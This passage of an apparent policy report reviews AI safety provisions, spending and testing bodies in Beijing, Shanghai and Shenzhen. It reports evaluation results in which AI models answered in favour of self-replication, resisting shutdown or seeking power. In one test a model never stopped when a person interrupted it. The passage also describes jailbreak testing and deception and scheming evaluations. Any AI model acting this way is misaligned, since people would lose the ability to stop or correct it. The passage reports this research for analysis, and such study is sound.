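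The city has also become more ambitious about AI in science. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Interpretation of Implementation Plan of Beijing for Accelerating AI-Empowered Scientific Research (2026–2028)* (2026) sets out 18 tasks, including autonomous laboratories and AI agents for research. This is the closest the city comes to the American expectation that AI will soon do much of the work of scientists. But in the broader 2026–2030 plan, these tools are mainly meant to advance fields such as medicine, new materials and weather forecasting. Officials do not mention using AI to build better AI.

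The best explanation for this support is that some officials think AGI is possible and want Beijing to have a share in it, but the spending doesn't show that they think it likely or close. A city can sensibly fund several projects that will probably fail if each costs little and one success would be very valuable. Beijing's 2026–2030 plan includes support for "non-consensus" research (非共识创新项目), meaning ideas that many experts doubt, and the industry plan includes fusion and computing in space. Zhu's institute also brings officials other benefits, including talented researchers and achievements to announce.

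There is less evidence that officials in Shanghai and Shenzhen expect AGI. Shanghai's 2025 call for basic research had ambitious topics but only enough money for small teams, and Shenzhen has used the term "general AI" for products such as robot hands.

### How much the cities spend

Spending is a rough check on these conclusions. Shanghai set aside 600 million yuan (about $84 million) for compute vouchers under its July 2025 measures. Four American technology companies announced about $650 billion of spending for 2026, nearly 8,000 times as much. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) describes American companies as spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, hoping to create AI that can match or exceed people at most intellectual tasks.

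| Who spends | On what | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai | Compute vouchers, 2025 measures | 600 million yuan ($84 million) |
| Beijing | Compute subsidies, 2023 to January 2026 | Over 700 million yuan (about $100 million) |
| Alibaba | Cloud and AI infrastructure over three years | Over 380 billion yuan ($52 billion) |
| Four American companies | Announced spending for 2026 | About $650 billion |

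The first and last rows show very different kinds of spending. Shanghai's vouchers cover part of the cost of renting computers that someone else has already bought, and officials designed them mainly to help firms with modest budgets. The American companies buy land, buildings and chips, which they also use for advertising, online shopping and cloud services. They expect to earn the money back from customers around the world. City governments don't have such customers, and American cities don't spend $650 billion on AI either.

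The gap between individual companies is much smaller. Alibaba's plan, which ChinaTalk cites, averages about $17.5 billion a year. Amazon's capital spending was $77.8 billion in 2024 and Microsoft's was $75.6 billion, each more than four times as much. Even these figures don't measure belief in AGI directly, because companies also build data centres to meet existing demand.

The voucher programs are too small to be an attempt by the cities to build AGI themselves. Shanghai's whole voucher budget would support only about $280 million of computing rent. Beijing's 15-year fund for AI and robotics is much larger but still averages less than $1 billion a year. By contrast, Beijing's planners want yearly investment in urban renewal, such as rebuilding old housing and replacing pipes, to exceed 300 billion yuan by 2030. That total includes private money, but it gives an idea of what the city considers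 a major undertaking.

Low spending is weaker evidence of what officials believe. An official who expected AGI soon might still spend little, assuming that companies such as Alibaba would pay to develop it and that the city's job was to provide power, sites and researchers. American export controls also limited how many advanced chips the cities could buy, however much they spent.

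## What safety provisions do the documents contain?

Most of the safety clauses in the cities' documents concern the content chatbots produce for the public, how companies protect data, and whether researchers follow ethical rules, rather than the dangers of AGI itself. The national registration check is also mainly about content, and the cities mostly help developers get through it.

### What the cities mean by 安全

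Many of these clauses use the word 安全 (*anquan*), which covers both "safety" and "security". Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a survey by a group that works on AI risk, defines safety as protecting people from harm an AI system might cause through accident or misuse, and security as protecting the system itself from attack.

English translations of these documents vary between "safety" and "security". When Beijing officials said in February 2023 that they would explore ways to govern 人工智能安全, China Daily's *北京:支持头部企业打造对标ChatGPT的大模型* (2023) translated the term as "artificial intelligence security". In CSET's translation of Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress' *Regulations for the Promotion of the Artificial Intelligence Industry in Shenzhen* (2022), an ethics committee drafts "ethical and security norms" in one line and manages "ethical and safety norms" in the next,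 probably for the same Chinese words.

Safety can also mean security of supply. The Shanghai Municipal People's Congress's *Shanghai Regulations on Promoting the Development of Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2022) are meant to secure the industry's supply chains as well as its products.

When a city offers to test a model for 安全 (safety or security), its officials might check whether the model repeats banned political claims, leaks personal data or can be hacked. They might also check whether it would help someone make a weapon. Only the weapon check concerns frontier safety, which means preventing severe harm from the most capable models, including loss of human control. Content security means keeping a model's output within legal and political limits.

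The clauses also differ in force. A few impose duties, but more often the city offers developers a service or encourages them to do something. The table sorts the main clauses in Beijing's and Shanghai's 2023 measures and in the AI regulations that Shanghai and Shenzhen passed in 2022. It omits Shenzhen's action plans because they mainly set tasks for officials.

| Document | Clause | Subject | Kind of risk | Force |
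|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing measures | 8 | Tools for cleaning and reviewing training data | Content and data security | Encouragement |
| | 9 | Benchmarks and a platform for evaluating models | Not stated | Service |
| | 18 | Secure tools; a trial of lighter supervision | Not stated | Encouragement |
| | 19 | Help with security assessment and algorithm filing | Mainly content security | Service |
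| | 20 | Protection of networks and personal data | Data security | Duty, in general terms |
| | 21 | Ethics platform and training | Ethics | Service |
| Shanghai measures | 2 | Centre for testing models | Safety or security; ethics | Service |
| | 6 | Preference for tested models in state purchasing | Whatever the tests cover | Encouragement |
| | 10 | Guidance on compliance | Mainly content security | Service |
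| Shanghai regulation | 16 | Voluntary testing of models | Not stated | Encouragement |
| | 65 | Reviews of listed high-risk products | Depends on the list | Duty |
| | 66 | Ethics expert committee | Ethics; health and public safety | Service |
| | 67 | Prohibited conduct | Public safety, privacy, discrimination | Duty |
| Shenzhen regulation | 36 | Testing and certification platforms | Safety or security; ethics | Service |
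| | 65 | Ethics committee | Ethics | Service and supervision |
| | 66 | Supervision by level of risk | Depends on the application | Duty |
| | 69 | Ethics rules and training for staff | Ethics | Duty |
| | 72 | Risk assessment; prohibited conduct | Public safety, privacy, discrimination | Duty |

No clause in the table is specifically about frontier safety. Some, such as a ban on products that endanger public safety, are broad enough to cover it, but officials would have to choose to apply them that way.

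### Beijing's clauses

In measure 9, the Beijing Municipal Government plans benchmarks for large models, software to automate the testing, and a platform where developers can have their models evaluated. Heide adds that officials wanted independent, non-profit organisations to create the benchmarks. Tests created by such organisations would be more credible than a developer's own, regardless of what they measured.

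The city's English version doesn't specify what the tests in Measure 9 should look for. A benchmark can measure performance, such as how well a model writes code, or safety, such as whether it would help with a cyberattack. Measure 9 is in the part of the document about building better models, between measures on data tools and on software and hardware for training, so officials probably had performance mainly in mind.

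The last four measures are about supervision. Under measure 19, city staff keep in regular contact with developers, help them strengthen their own security checks, and guide them through the national assessment and filing. Measure 20 is meant to clarify who is responsible for network security and personal data, and to tighten the way companies manage them.

Measure 21 supports China's system of science and technology ethics review (科技伦理审查), in which committees examine research for ethical risk. Beijing offered a public platform and training, including in how to conduct reviews. The national government had extended these reviews to AI in 2023, but a year later *The State of AI Safety in China* found little information on how companies and institutes carried them out.

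The draft of Beijing's 2023–2025 plan is more ambitious. Its third task is to research "trustworthy AI", meaning systems that are stable, explainable, fair and safe, and to develop a scheme for grading how far a model can be trusted. Stability and explainability also matter for frontier safety, because developers can't easily correct a system if they can't predict or understand its behaviour. But the task also covers privacy and encryption, and officials didn't link any of it to the most capable models.

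In the draft's sixteenth task, officials proposed only to "explore" having a second group of experts re-check an ethics committee's decision when an AI project carries high ethical risk. Such a review could be a useful safeguard, since an institute's own committee may be reluctant to block its colleagues' work.

The city's partnership plan for general AI also did not include safety among its main fields. The South China Morning Post reports that the 39 partners would focus mainly on compute, large models, data, applications and investment. The plan apparently included no organisation to test developers' models for dangerous abilities.

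### Intent alignment

Beijing's program refers to "intent alignment" (人类意图对齐), or making a model do what its users or developers intend. Heide reports that the city government seemed keen on more alignment work and calls such work a critical part of safety research at some leading developers. If Beijing was funding it to keep future systems under control, the program took frontier safety more seriously than its other clauses suggest.

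Heide was summarising both the 21 measures and the partnership plan, and he doesn't attribute the phrase to a particular measure. It doesn't appear in the official English version of the measures, which condenses each one to a few sentences. It most likely comes from measure 7, on algorithms, where the English version mentions new techniques for optimising a model's parameters. If so, alignment would be one of several ways to make a model work better, not part of the city's supervision of AI.

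That reading fits how developers were using the term at the time. In 2022 Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI described a method for aligning language models with their users' intent. They first trained GPT-3 on good answers that people had written. They then had people rank the model's answers from best to worst and used the rankings to train it further. The resulting model, InstructGPT, was more truthful than GPT-3 and produced less toxic text. People preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

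A city that wanted a rival to ChatGPT would have supported alignment research even if it had no interest in safety. Alignment made a model more pleasant to use and let a small model compete with one more than 100 times its size, which would appeal to officials short of chips.

But researchers in Beijing also knew the other meaning of "alignment". In *Theories, Techniques, and Evaluation of AI Alignment*, a survey from Peking University, Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2024) define it as making AI behave in line with human intentions and values. They warn that the risks of failure grow as systems become more capable, and quote the 2023 statement in which hundreds of experts and public figures compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. An official who asked local scientists about alignment could well have heard this argument.

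The reference to intent alignment is good evidence that Beijing's officials had technical advice, but weak evidence that they feared losing control of AI. Intent alignment also covers only part of frontier safety, because a model that does what its user wants will help the user build a weapon unless the developer has trained it to refuse.

### Shanghai's testing centre

Shanghai's 2023 measures are more specific about testing. In measure 2, the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization and its partner agencies planned a national-level centre to test large models for performance, 安全 (safety or security), ethics and compatibility. Compatibility probably refers to whether a model runs properly on particular chips and software. The agencies encouraged developers to use the centre but didn't require it, and they didn't say what a model would need to do to pass.

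Measure 6 gives developers a commercial reason to take the tests. The agencies ask the city's state-owned companies and public institutions to find uses for large models and to prefer products that have undergone testing and evaluation. A developer that had taken the tests would then have an advantage over an untested rival when selling to a city hospital, for example. The city needs no new law for this because it is only influencing what its own organisations buy.

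The effect on safety depends on what the testers check and how buyers use the results. The measure gives preference to tested models but doesn't require a particular score. A buyer could satisfy it by choosing a model tested mainly for performance. It also affects only products for sale, so a developer could train a much more capable model for its own use without having the centre test it.

Shanghai had already encouraged testing in its 2022 regulation. Article 16 encourages developers whose models affect the public interest to send test reports to the city and explain in plain language how the model works and what it is for. Officials would also explore creating a city register of tested models, with attention to training data and algorithm design. If the city made these reports compulsory, it would learn more about local models than it could from the voluntary tests.

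### Security assessment and algorithm filing

The strictest requirement in the programs comes from national rules. Providers of internet services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability" (具有舆论属性或社会动员能力) must complete a security assessment (安全评估) and file details of their algorithms with the internet regulator (算法备案). The official phrase refers to services that could influence what many people think or do, and the standard example is a chatbot open to the public.

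Beijing and Shanghai promise guidance with these procedures, but their own documents add no further test.

*The State of AI Safety in China* expected a February 2024 technical standard from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, to guide the assessments. The standard covers where the training data came from, what it contains and what the model produces.

One test samples at least 4,000 items from the training data, and at least 96% of them must comply with the rules.

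If testers draw the sample at random, the test gives a good estimate of how much of a collection breaks the rules. When the true share is 4%, the estimate will usually be within about 0.6 percentage points. But the test is poorly suited to finding rare material. Suppose a collection has a billion documents, 1,000 of which would give real help to someone making a biological weapon. A sample of 4,000 has about a 0.4% chance of including any of them. Even if it did, the collection could still pass, because the standard allows up to 160 failures.

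The 96% threshold makes sense for most content security problems, because a small amount of bad data may not matter much. But even a few documents containing dangerous technical knowledge might matter, so a developer would need to search for them deliberately and then test whether the finished model could use that knowledge.

The standard lists "long-term" risks that include deception, self-replication, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. According to *The State of AI Safety in China*, though, it contains no concrete measures against them. A developer could meet its detailed requirements without showing that its model was safe in any of these respects.

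The assessment could also come too late. The rules don't cover models that a company keeps in-house, so a developer could lose control of a powerful model, or thieves could copy it, before the assessment began.

Still, the system shows Chinese regulators who is offering what, and gives them experience of making developers submit to checks before release. By spring 2024 companies had registered at least 117 generative AI products and more than 900 algorithms for generating or altering text, images, sound and video. Concordia AI argues that regulators could use the same tools for frontier AI. They would have to add new tests, but could build on the existing procedure.

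In the Jamestown Foundation brief, Johnson goes further and argues that developing AGI successfully would bind the resulting models to Party-state governance and shape how developers align them. Content checks could be an early form of that control. But a model's political obedience is only limited evidence that people control it. It could give approved answers about Chinese history and still deceive its developers about what it was doing on their computers.

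In October 2025, draft measures for Beijing's sub-centre offered up to 1 million yuan for a newly registered generative AI service and up to 200,000 yuan for a registered "deep synthesis" algorithm, which generates or alters media. The product also had to be in successful use. Such rewards may help small companies afford the paperwork. They also give local officials a reason to want more models approved, in addition to the credit they get for a high total.

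### The 2022 regulations in Shanghai and Shenzhen

The cities' firmest rules are in two regulations that predate their large-model programs and took effect shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Both regulations mainly promote the industry, but each has a chapter on governance.

Shenzhen and Shanghai both divide AI products by risk. In Shenzhen, high-risk applications need an advance assessment and risk warnings. Providers of other applications disclose information beforehand, and officials follow up later. Shanghai's Article 65 calls for a list of high-risk products and services, whose providers would have to pass a compliance review based on necessity, legitimacy and controllability. Of these criteria, controllability is the most relevant to losing control of an AI system, but the article doesn't define it.

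Neither law names the high-risk products. Both legislatures left the details to separate rules from their city governments, so the strength of the system depends on those rules. Shanghai's regulation also lets departments list minor violations that they will not punish.

Shenzhen's regulation sorts risk by how and where people use a system, and how widely its effects spread. This suits AI with a single purpose. Officials can sensibly treat software that helps diagnose cancer as riskier than software that recommends films. But a large model might do both jobs, as well as many that its developer never considered, so the danger of a very capable model is hard to classify until somebody builds a product with it.

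Each city also provided for an ethics body. Shanghai's is a committee of experts that drafts guidelines, advises departments and assesses potential risks in areas such as health and public safety. Shenzhen's has more authority on paper, because its duties include assessing and supervising how well AI companies follow ethical norms. It is also supposed to study the effects of data and algorithms on employment.

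Shenzhen's industry and information technology bureau handles the daily work of the city's ethics committee. The bureau is also responsible for promoting the AI industry and gives grants to AI companies. Its staff would know the companies well but would also have a reason to avoid embarrassing them. Neither regulation explicitly gives its ethics body the power to stop a project.

Companies in Shenzhen must include ethical rules in their codes of conduct and train staff in ethical and security risks. Under Article 72, they must also assess how their products might harm national interests, public security, commercial order or personal rights. The article doesn't require them to publish the assessment or send it to the city, so a careless company might do very little.

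Both cities prohibit similar conduct. Companies may not provide products that endanger national security, violate privacy or discriminate against users on grounds such as race or religion, and they may not use algorithms to cheat consumers. A model that helped terrorists make a weapon would presumably break the national security rule. But that rule only forbids the outcome, and neither city tells developers how to find out in advance whether their model could cause it. For penalties, Shenzhen refers to national laws on matters such as security, personal information and consumer rights.

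Other articles make it easier to try new products. Shenzhen lets companies run trials of low-risk products that no national or local standard covers, as long as the products meet advanced international standards, except in areas involving national security, the public interest or personal safety. Shanghai allows any AI innovation that the law doesn't expressly prohibit, although under Article 9 officials will explore "negative lists" of prohibited activities for AI research and applications. The city could in principle use such a list to ban dangerous kinds of experiment.

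### Concordia AI's seven categories

Concordia AI compared recent local government policies and found seven kinds of measures relevant to safety. The comparison covers Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong and several other provinces, so it includes Guangdong's policy on general AI but not Shenzhen's own documents. The table matches these categories to clauses in the Beijing and Shanghai documents.

| Category | Beijing | Shanghai measures, 2023 |
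|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Intent alignment, reported by Heide | No clause |
| Early warning of risks | Draft plan: anticipate social risks and ethical problems | No clause |
| International cooperation | Draft plan: take part in global AI governance | Exchanges on large models in the Lingang zone |
| Supervision before release | Help with national assessment and filing | Help with national assessment and filing |
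| Science and technology ethics | Training; expert re-checks in the draft plan | Ethics tests at the testing centre |
| Safety or security testing | Evaluation platform | Testing centre; preference for tested models |
| Watermarking and provenance | No clause in the English version of the measures | No clause on model output |

Watermarking means marking AI-generated material so that people or software can recognise it. It helps against fraud and false news but does little to reduce a model's other dangers.

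Beijing has provisions in six of the seven categories, but the clauses themselves are weak. For example, the draft plan mentions anticipating risks in part of one sentence in its statement of principles, and makes no office responsible for it. Shanghai's international exchanges could be entirely about business. The categories show which subjects officials thought worth mentioning, but a mention may commit a city to little.

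Concordia AI concluded that the local policies mainly aimed to speed up development. Its stronger claim was that a modest clause on testing or alignment in Beijing could be a first version of a national rule, because Chinese governments often try out policies locally before adopting them nationally.

### What the documents leave out

The clauses in Beijing's and Shanghai's measures and in the two regulations lack four things that a plan for frontier safety would normally include.

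The documents contain no capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which stricter rules begin. A threshold might be the point at which a model can give a beginner substantial help with a biological weapon. The regulations' high-risk categories serve a related purpose, but officials categorize products by how people use them.

The documents also set no conditions under which a developer must stop training a model, keep it from the public or withdraw it. The draft of Beijing's 2023–2025 plan included the hope that an early form of general AI would appear by 2025 (通用人工智能雏形显现), but officials didn't define "early form" or propose any special precautions for when it arrived.

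The clauses also do not require developers to report accidents or near misses with their models. Shenzhen's Article 70 encourages people to report violations of laws and ethical norms to the industry bureau, which could help an employee who noticed something wrong. But a model can behave dangerously without anyone breaking a rule, and these are often the incidents other developers most need to hear about.

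Finally, the documents contain no plan for a loss of control, such as an AI agent that copies itself to other computers or resists being shut down. A basic plan would name the officials in charge and give them a way to reach data centre operators quickly. Beijing and Shanghai are unusually well placed to write one because they already run platforms that track which chips are in use.

Later documents focus more on applications than on these gaps. In the 2024 "AI+" plan, the Beijing Municipal Commission of Development and Reform and its partner agencies proposed a large model for content security. It would automatically review text, images, sound and video so that internet companies need fewer human censors. The city's internet regulator and police are responsible for the project. The proposal treats AI as a tool for enforcing rules on what people post online, rather than addressing what the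 model itself might do.

Beijing's plan for AI in education, which carries out part of the "AI+" plan, lists ethical problems, ideological risks and lazy thinking among the dangers. Schools and officials are to manage them through technical tests, guidelines and public oversight.

In draft measures from February 2025, Zhongguancun Science City officials proposed spending up to 100 million yuan a year on shared technical platforms, including ones for evaluating large models and for "safety and ethics" (安全伦理). The builder of a platform could receive up to 30 million yuan. The same budget would also cover platforms for testing chips and checking whether hardware and software work together, so safety might get only a small part of it. The draft places no safety duties on developers.

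Wang lists safety governance as one of the nine areas in Beijing's January 2026 plan. The separate heading suggests that officials now see it as a distinct field of work. Xinhua's *Beijing targets trillion-yuan AI industry within two years under new action plan* (2026) instead emphasizes technical breakthroughs, data, applications and talent.

### Whether these rules are a city's job

A defender of the cities could argue that the central government should set the rules for dangerous AI. A harmful model would affect people outside Beijing too, and developers would struggle to follow different safety rules in every city. Cities also compete for companies, so if Shanghai alone required an expensive test, some developers might move to Hangzhou to avoid it.

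The central government has written most of the recent rules. In August 2025 it published draft national measures on AI ethics review, which CSET translated as MIIT's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2025). MIIT and other departments released the final version on 2 April 2026 (machine translation in *Chinese Government on AI Ethics*, 2026). The following month TC260 issued guidelines on ethics and safety that stress human leadership over AI systems (Jiang and Shi, *Guideline calls for human-centric AI*, 2026). A city that had written its own detailed rules in 2023 might have had to rewrite them within three years.

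Two groups of Chinese scholars who wanted stronger rules had published drafts of a national AI law by spring 2024. Their main proposals, as summarised in *The State of AI Safety in China*, include licences for some risky models, special oversight of models above a certain size, and a provision on aligning AGI with human values. Size is a crude threshold, since a small model can be dangerous and a large one harmless, but regulators can apply it before training begins. Such provisions were therefore part of the Chinese debate, although the cities didn't adopt them.

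Shenzhen's 2022 regulation weakens the reply's otherwise persuasive argument about binding rules. The official explanation of the regulation noted that China had no national law specifically for the AI industry and presented the city as a pioneer in governing it. Shenzhen's legislators evidently didn't think they had to wait for the central government, and they could have returned to the subject after large models appeared.

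The cities can also attach conditions to their subsidies without new laws. Their compute vouchers already carry conditions, such as the ban on ownership ties between supplier and developer. Officials could just as easily require a developer to test its model for dangerous abilities, or to report serious incidents, before it collects a voucher. A company that disliked the condition could turn down the subsidy.

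Such a condition would mostly affect smaller firms. The largest developers are the most likely to build a dangerous model, but the vouchers cover so little of their spending that those developers could easily do without them.

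## What became of the safety provisions?

Beijing and Shanghai did more on safety after 2023 than their measures had promised. Both governments founded AI safety laboratories in 2024, and city-backed researchers now test models for some dangers that the 2023 clauses left out, such as help with weapons and resistance to human control. But these researchers have no known power to make a developer change or withhold a model, and no known subsidy in the three cities depends on passing such a test.

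### The laboratories of 2024

Several Shanghai government departments set up the Shanghai AI Safety and Governance Laboratory on 8 July 2024. The laboratory is a partnership between a local centre that certifies information security and the governance researchers of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, an older city-backed institute that trains its own large models. Beijing government departments followed on 3 September with the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*.

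A review of 2024 in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* found no news of activity by the newer Shanghai body since its founding, and no evaluation or tool seems to have appeared under its name since then. It may have been mostly a new name for work its two parent organizations were already doing.

Beijing's institute has been much busier. Its director, Zeng Yi, is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who works on AI ethics and safety. His deputy, Wei Kai, runs AI research at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the industry ministry's think tank. A profile from Beijing Normal University lists partners at Peking and Tsinghua universities and several companies, and names the city's economy and information technology bureau as the supervisor. That bureau also distributes Beijing's compute vouchers, so the same officials oversee the institute and are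 responsible for growing the industry.

It is unclear how many staff the institute has or how much the city pays for it. The institute's main evaluation, *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), lists 21 authors. Of these, 20 name the institute as an affiliation, but 19 of those also name another organisation, usually a laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. This suggests that the institute is largely Zeng's existing research group with a city mandate.

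Beijing also has a city key laboratory for "safe AI and superalignment". Superalignment means control over systems more capable than people. The city presented the laboratory at a Zhongguancun Forum as part of a group of safety organisations, according to Beijing Normal University's *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established*. The academy's Institute of Automation leads it. Beijing Normal University's *Laboratory Profile* lists among its aims risk control for frontier models and superintelligence, and guardrails for the development of AGI. Nothing in the 2023 measures is as direct. The scientists probably chose the wording, but someone in the city government was willing to put Beijing's name to it.

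### ForesightSafety Bench

The institute published its evaluation in February 2026. Tong and colleagues sorted risks into 94 types, from privacy and hate speech to accidents with robots, and tested 22 American and Chinese models. Seven of the types are catastrophic risks:

- copying itself without permission
- helping with weapons of mass destruction
- acting on its own in ways nobody intended
- seeking power or resisting shutdown
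- drifting away from the goals people gave it
- destabilising military decisions
- making people so dependent that they stop deciding for themselves

For each type, the researchers wrote scenarios and put them to the models as questions. They used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to grade every answer against a scoring guide. A model's score for each type is the percentage of its answers graded unsafe, and its overall catastrophic score is the average of the seven.

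The table compares those scores with the results for ordinary harmful content, such as insults, fraud and pornography. The researchers ran the content tests twice, once with direct requests and once with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

| Model (developer) | Harmful content, direct request | Harmful content, jailbreak | Catastrophic risks |
|---|---|---|---|
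| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 0% | 0.1% | 12% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 0.3% | 0.7% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview (Google) | 2.3% | 3.5% | 29% |
| GLM-4.7 (Zhipu) | 3.0% | 2.4% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (DeepSeek) | 0.3% | 9.6% | 56% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 (ByteDance) | 2.0% | 4.6% | 68% |

Chinese models that almost never produced harmful content on request did much worse on the catastrophic scenarios. Doubao-Seed-1.8 gave an unsafe answer to every question about self-replication and to 93% of those about power and control. Tong and colleagues suggest that developers have trained their models for years against the familiar dangers and have had little practice with the newer ones. China's registration process, which focuses on content, would also encourage developers to concentrate on the familiar dangers. But registration can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-4o scored 61% on the catastrophic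 scenarios and Kimi K2.5 did slightly better than Google's model.

These scores measure what a model says it would do. A model that says it would copy itself to another server may not have the skill to do it, and one that gives reassuring answers may behave differently when carrying out a task. GPT-5.2 gave no unsafe answers about power and control, but it failed every time in a separate test of whether models stop when a person interrupts a long task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed that test in 2% of cases. Beijing's officials can therefore learn more from the catastrophic-risk scores about a model's tendencies than about its dangerous capabilities, and a rule that applies only above a certain level of ability would need a different kind of test.

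The exact percentages may also be unreliable. Most self-replication scores are multiples of 3.33, which suggests that the test used about 30 scenarios. With so few, a score of 50% could easily be off by 18 points. GPT-4o was also both the judge and one of the models tested.

The science results look odder still, because every model tested scored between 51% and 63% on pharmacy without any jailbreak. Tong and colleagues think ordinary scientific questions may act as accidental jailbreaks. It seems at least as likely that the judge counted harmless facts about medicines as dangerous, because Claude Haiku 4.5's overall science score fell from 25% to under 2% when the researchers added real jailbreaks. Even so, the gap between 12% and 68% on catastrophic risks is wide enough that it probably reflects a real difference between models.

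By the time the results came out, the public could already use these models, and developers have since released newer ones. It is unclear whether any company changed a model because of the findings. Beijing's city government could have asked at least one of them, Zhipu, directly, since the city's AI fund owns shares in it.

### Shanghai's tests and its missing centre

In Shanghai, the serious testing happens at the Shanghai AI Laboratory. In July 2025 it published a strategy for managing frontier risks, written with Concordia AI, together with results from its own evaluations (AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*). Tong and colleagues, who treat this work as a forerunner of their own, list its seven subjects:

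- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- deception and scheming
- AI research that runs without human control
- self-replication
- collusion

Paul Triolo, a contributor to Asia Society's account of the 2026 World AI Conference, thinks the laboratory may be China's most technically capable evaluator, because people who train large models learn things about them that outside testers can't. But training models also makes it an awkward choice for the role, since it would be judging its competitors. Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory can demand early access to models from Alibaba or DeepSeek, or that its findings affect whether a model gets approval.

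Triolo also describes a division of labour in which Shanghai builds the testing infrastructure and Beijing works out which risks to test for and why. This is slightly oversimplified, since Zeng's group in Beijing tested 22 models itself.

It is unclear whether the national-level testing centre that Shanghai promised in its 2023 measures ever opened. The closest match is a city-owned testing and certification company that the mayor inaugurated in 2025. According to Shanghai's state-owned assets commission, the company has 5 billion yuan of registered capital, took over four public testing bodies and covers nine fields, including AI, transport and new energy. The commission does not connect the company to the 2023 plan. Shanghai also asked state buyers to prefer tested models, but if the centre doesn't exist, there is no obvious test for those buyers to rely on.

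Beijing opened a testing centre on 1 March 2026 in Mentougou, a western district that is trying to attract AI companies. The centre tests data and AI security, assesses risks and works on standards (Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Data & AI Security Testing Center Inaugurated* (2026)). The announcement doesn't mention weapons or loss of control, so the centre will probably deal mostly with leaks, attacks and compliance. A standards institute that opened elsewhere in the city in August 2024 also covers risk prevention, among many other subjects (China Daily's *First AI standardization research institution settles in Beijing E-Town* (2024)).

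Shenzhen seems to have no equivalent of its own. A joint laboratory for the "secure development" of generative AI was unveiled there, but Guangdong's internet regulator and the provincial branch of the national cybersecurity emergency team lead it, according to City University of Macau's *Associate Dean Zhu Tianqing Attends the Unveiling Ceremony*. One of the laboratory's tasks is to support the security assessments that companies need for registration. That should help Shenzhen's developers, but it adds no test for frontier risks.

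### The audit tool for agents

City-backed researchers reacted fastest to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that spread quickly in China in early 2026. People install it on their own computers and let it run programs and use websites for them. On 18 March the Beijing institute and the key laboratory released a free tool called Foresight ClawAudit, which scans an installation at more than 30 points and looks for over 270 known weaknesses (China Daily (2026)). It warns users and leaves the repairs to them.

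Such a scan can find a security hole that an attacker might use, but it probably can't predict that the agent will misunderstand an instruction. Researchers in Shanghai had studied that problem a month earlier. In *A Trajectory-Based Safety Audit of Clawdbot (OpenClaw)*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the agent 34 test tasks and logged every message and action. An automated judge and human reviewers assessed the logs. The agent was mostly dependable on routine work. Most failures came when the request was vague or open-ended, or when a harmful request looked innocent, because a small misreading could then lead to a damaging action. Two of the five authors work at the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

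Both projects are useful public services, and neither puts any obligation on the companies that offer agents.

### Have the cities led or followed?

Concordia AI suggested in 2024 that modest local clauses on testing or alignment might be first versions of national rules. Enough has happened since to check whether the local clauses came first.

| Subject | First known city step | First known national step |
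|---|---|---|
| Security assessment before release | Help for applicants, May 2023 | Already in place |
| Tests of a model's ethics | Beijing's "AI+" plan, July 2024 | CAICT's benchmark, April 2024 |
| Organisations for AI safety | Shanghai and Beijing laboratories, July and September 2024 | National association, February 2025 |
| Weapons misuse and deception by models | Shanghai AI Laboratory's evaluations, July 2025 | Named in a technical standard, February 2024 |
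| Sharing reports of safety incidents | None found | National framework, September 2024 |
| Security of OpenClaw | Beijing's audit tool, March 2026 | Industry ministry's warning, February 2026 |

The cities came before the national government only in founding organisations, and the national government did not build on those organisations. Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association around the Paris AI summit of February 2025. It is a network that represents the country in talks with foreign safety institutes. Its members include the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Institute of Automation. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* points out that the two city laboratories of 2024 are not among them. Carnegie Endowment (2025) thinks the government backed the association mainly to take part in global discussions, which would explain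 a preference for well-known institutions.

National standards also go further than any city text in naming dangers. In September 2024 TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, published a safety governance framework that lists risks including help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI becoming uncontrollable. Concordia AI noted at the time that the framework's technical measures mostly did not address those risks. The committee issued a second version a year later (Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*) and a third in September 2026, according to Concordia AI.

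Compute vouchers moved in the other direction, from the cities to national policy, but a city can spend its own money without permission.

City-backed scientists may still influence national rules through seats on a national standards committee's working group. Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs the AI safety working group that TC260 set up in March 2026. Wei Kai, the deputy director of Beijing's institute, is a vice-chair, but he represents CAICT. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that at the first meeting Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks. The committee's six priorities for 2026 include agents and safety guardrails, but none is specifically about weapons or loss of control. CAICT added both subjects to its own benchmark in February 2026, but the tests it then announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the new risks.

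Shanghai has recently been most visible as a host for international AI governance. In July 2025, its government supported a new centre for global AI governance at Fudan University (CGAIG), which focuses on international rules and training (Shanghai Municipal Government, *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025*, 2025). A year later, 29 countries signed an agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in the city. Its early program is mostly training and access to computing for developing countries. Neither Shanghai nor Beijing seems to have issued its own safety rule since the July 2026 conference.

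Two of Asia Society's contributors left that conference with different impressions. Triolo thought Chinese discussion of 安全 was beginning to include loss of control and weapons. Alvin Wang Graylin heard from people close to the regulators that in practice the word still means security and control of information. Both can be right, because Triolo was mostly describing research institutes, while Graylin was mostly describing the officials who approve models.

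### Who can hold a model back

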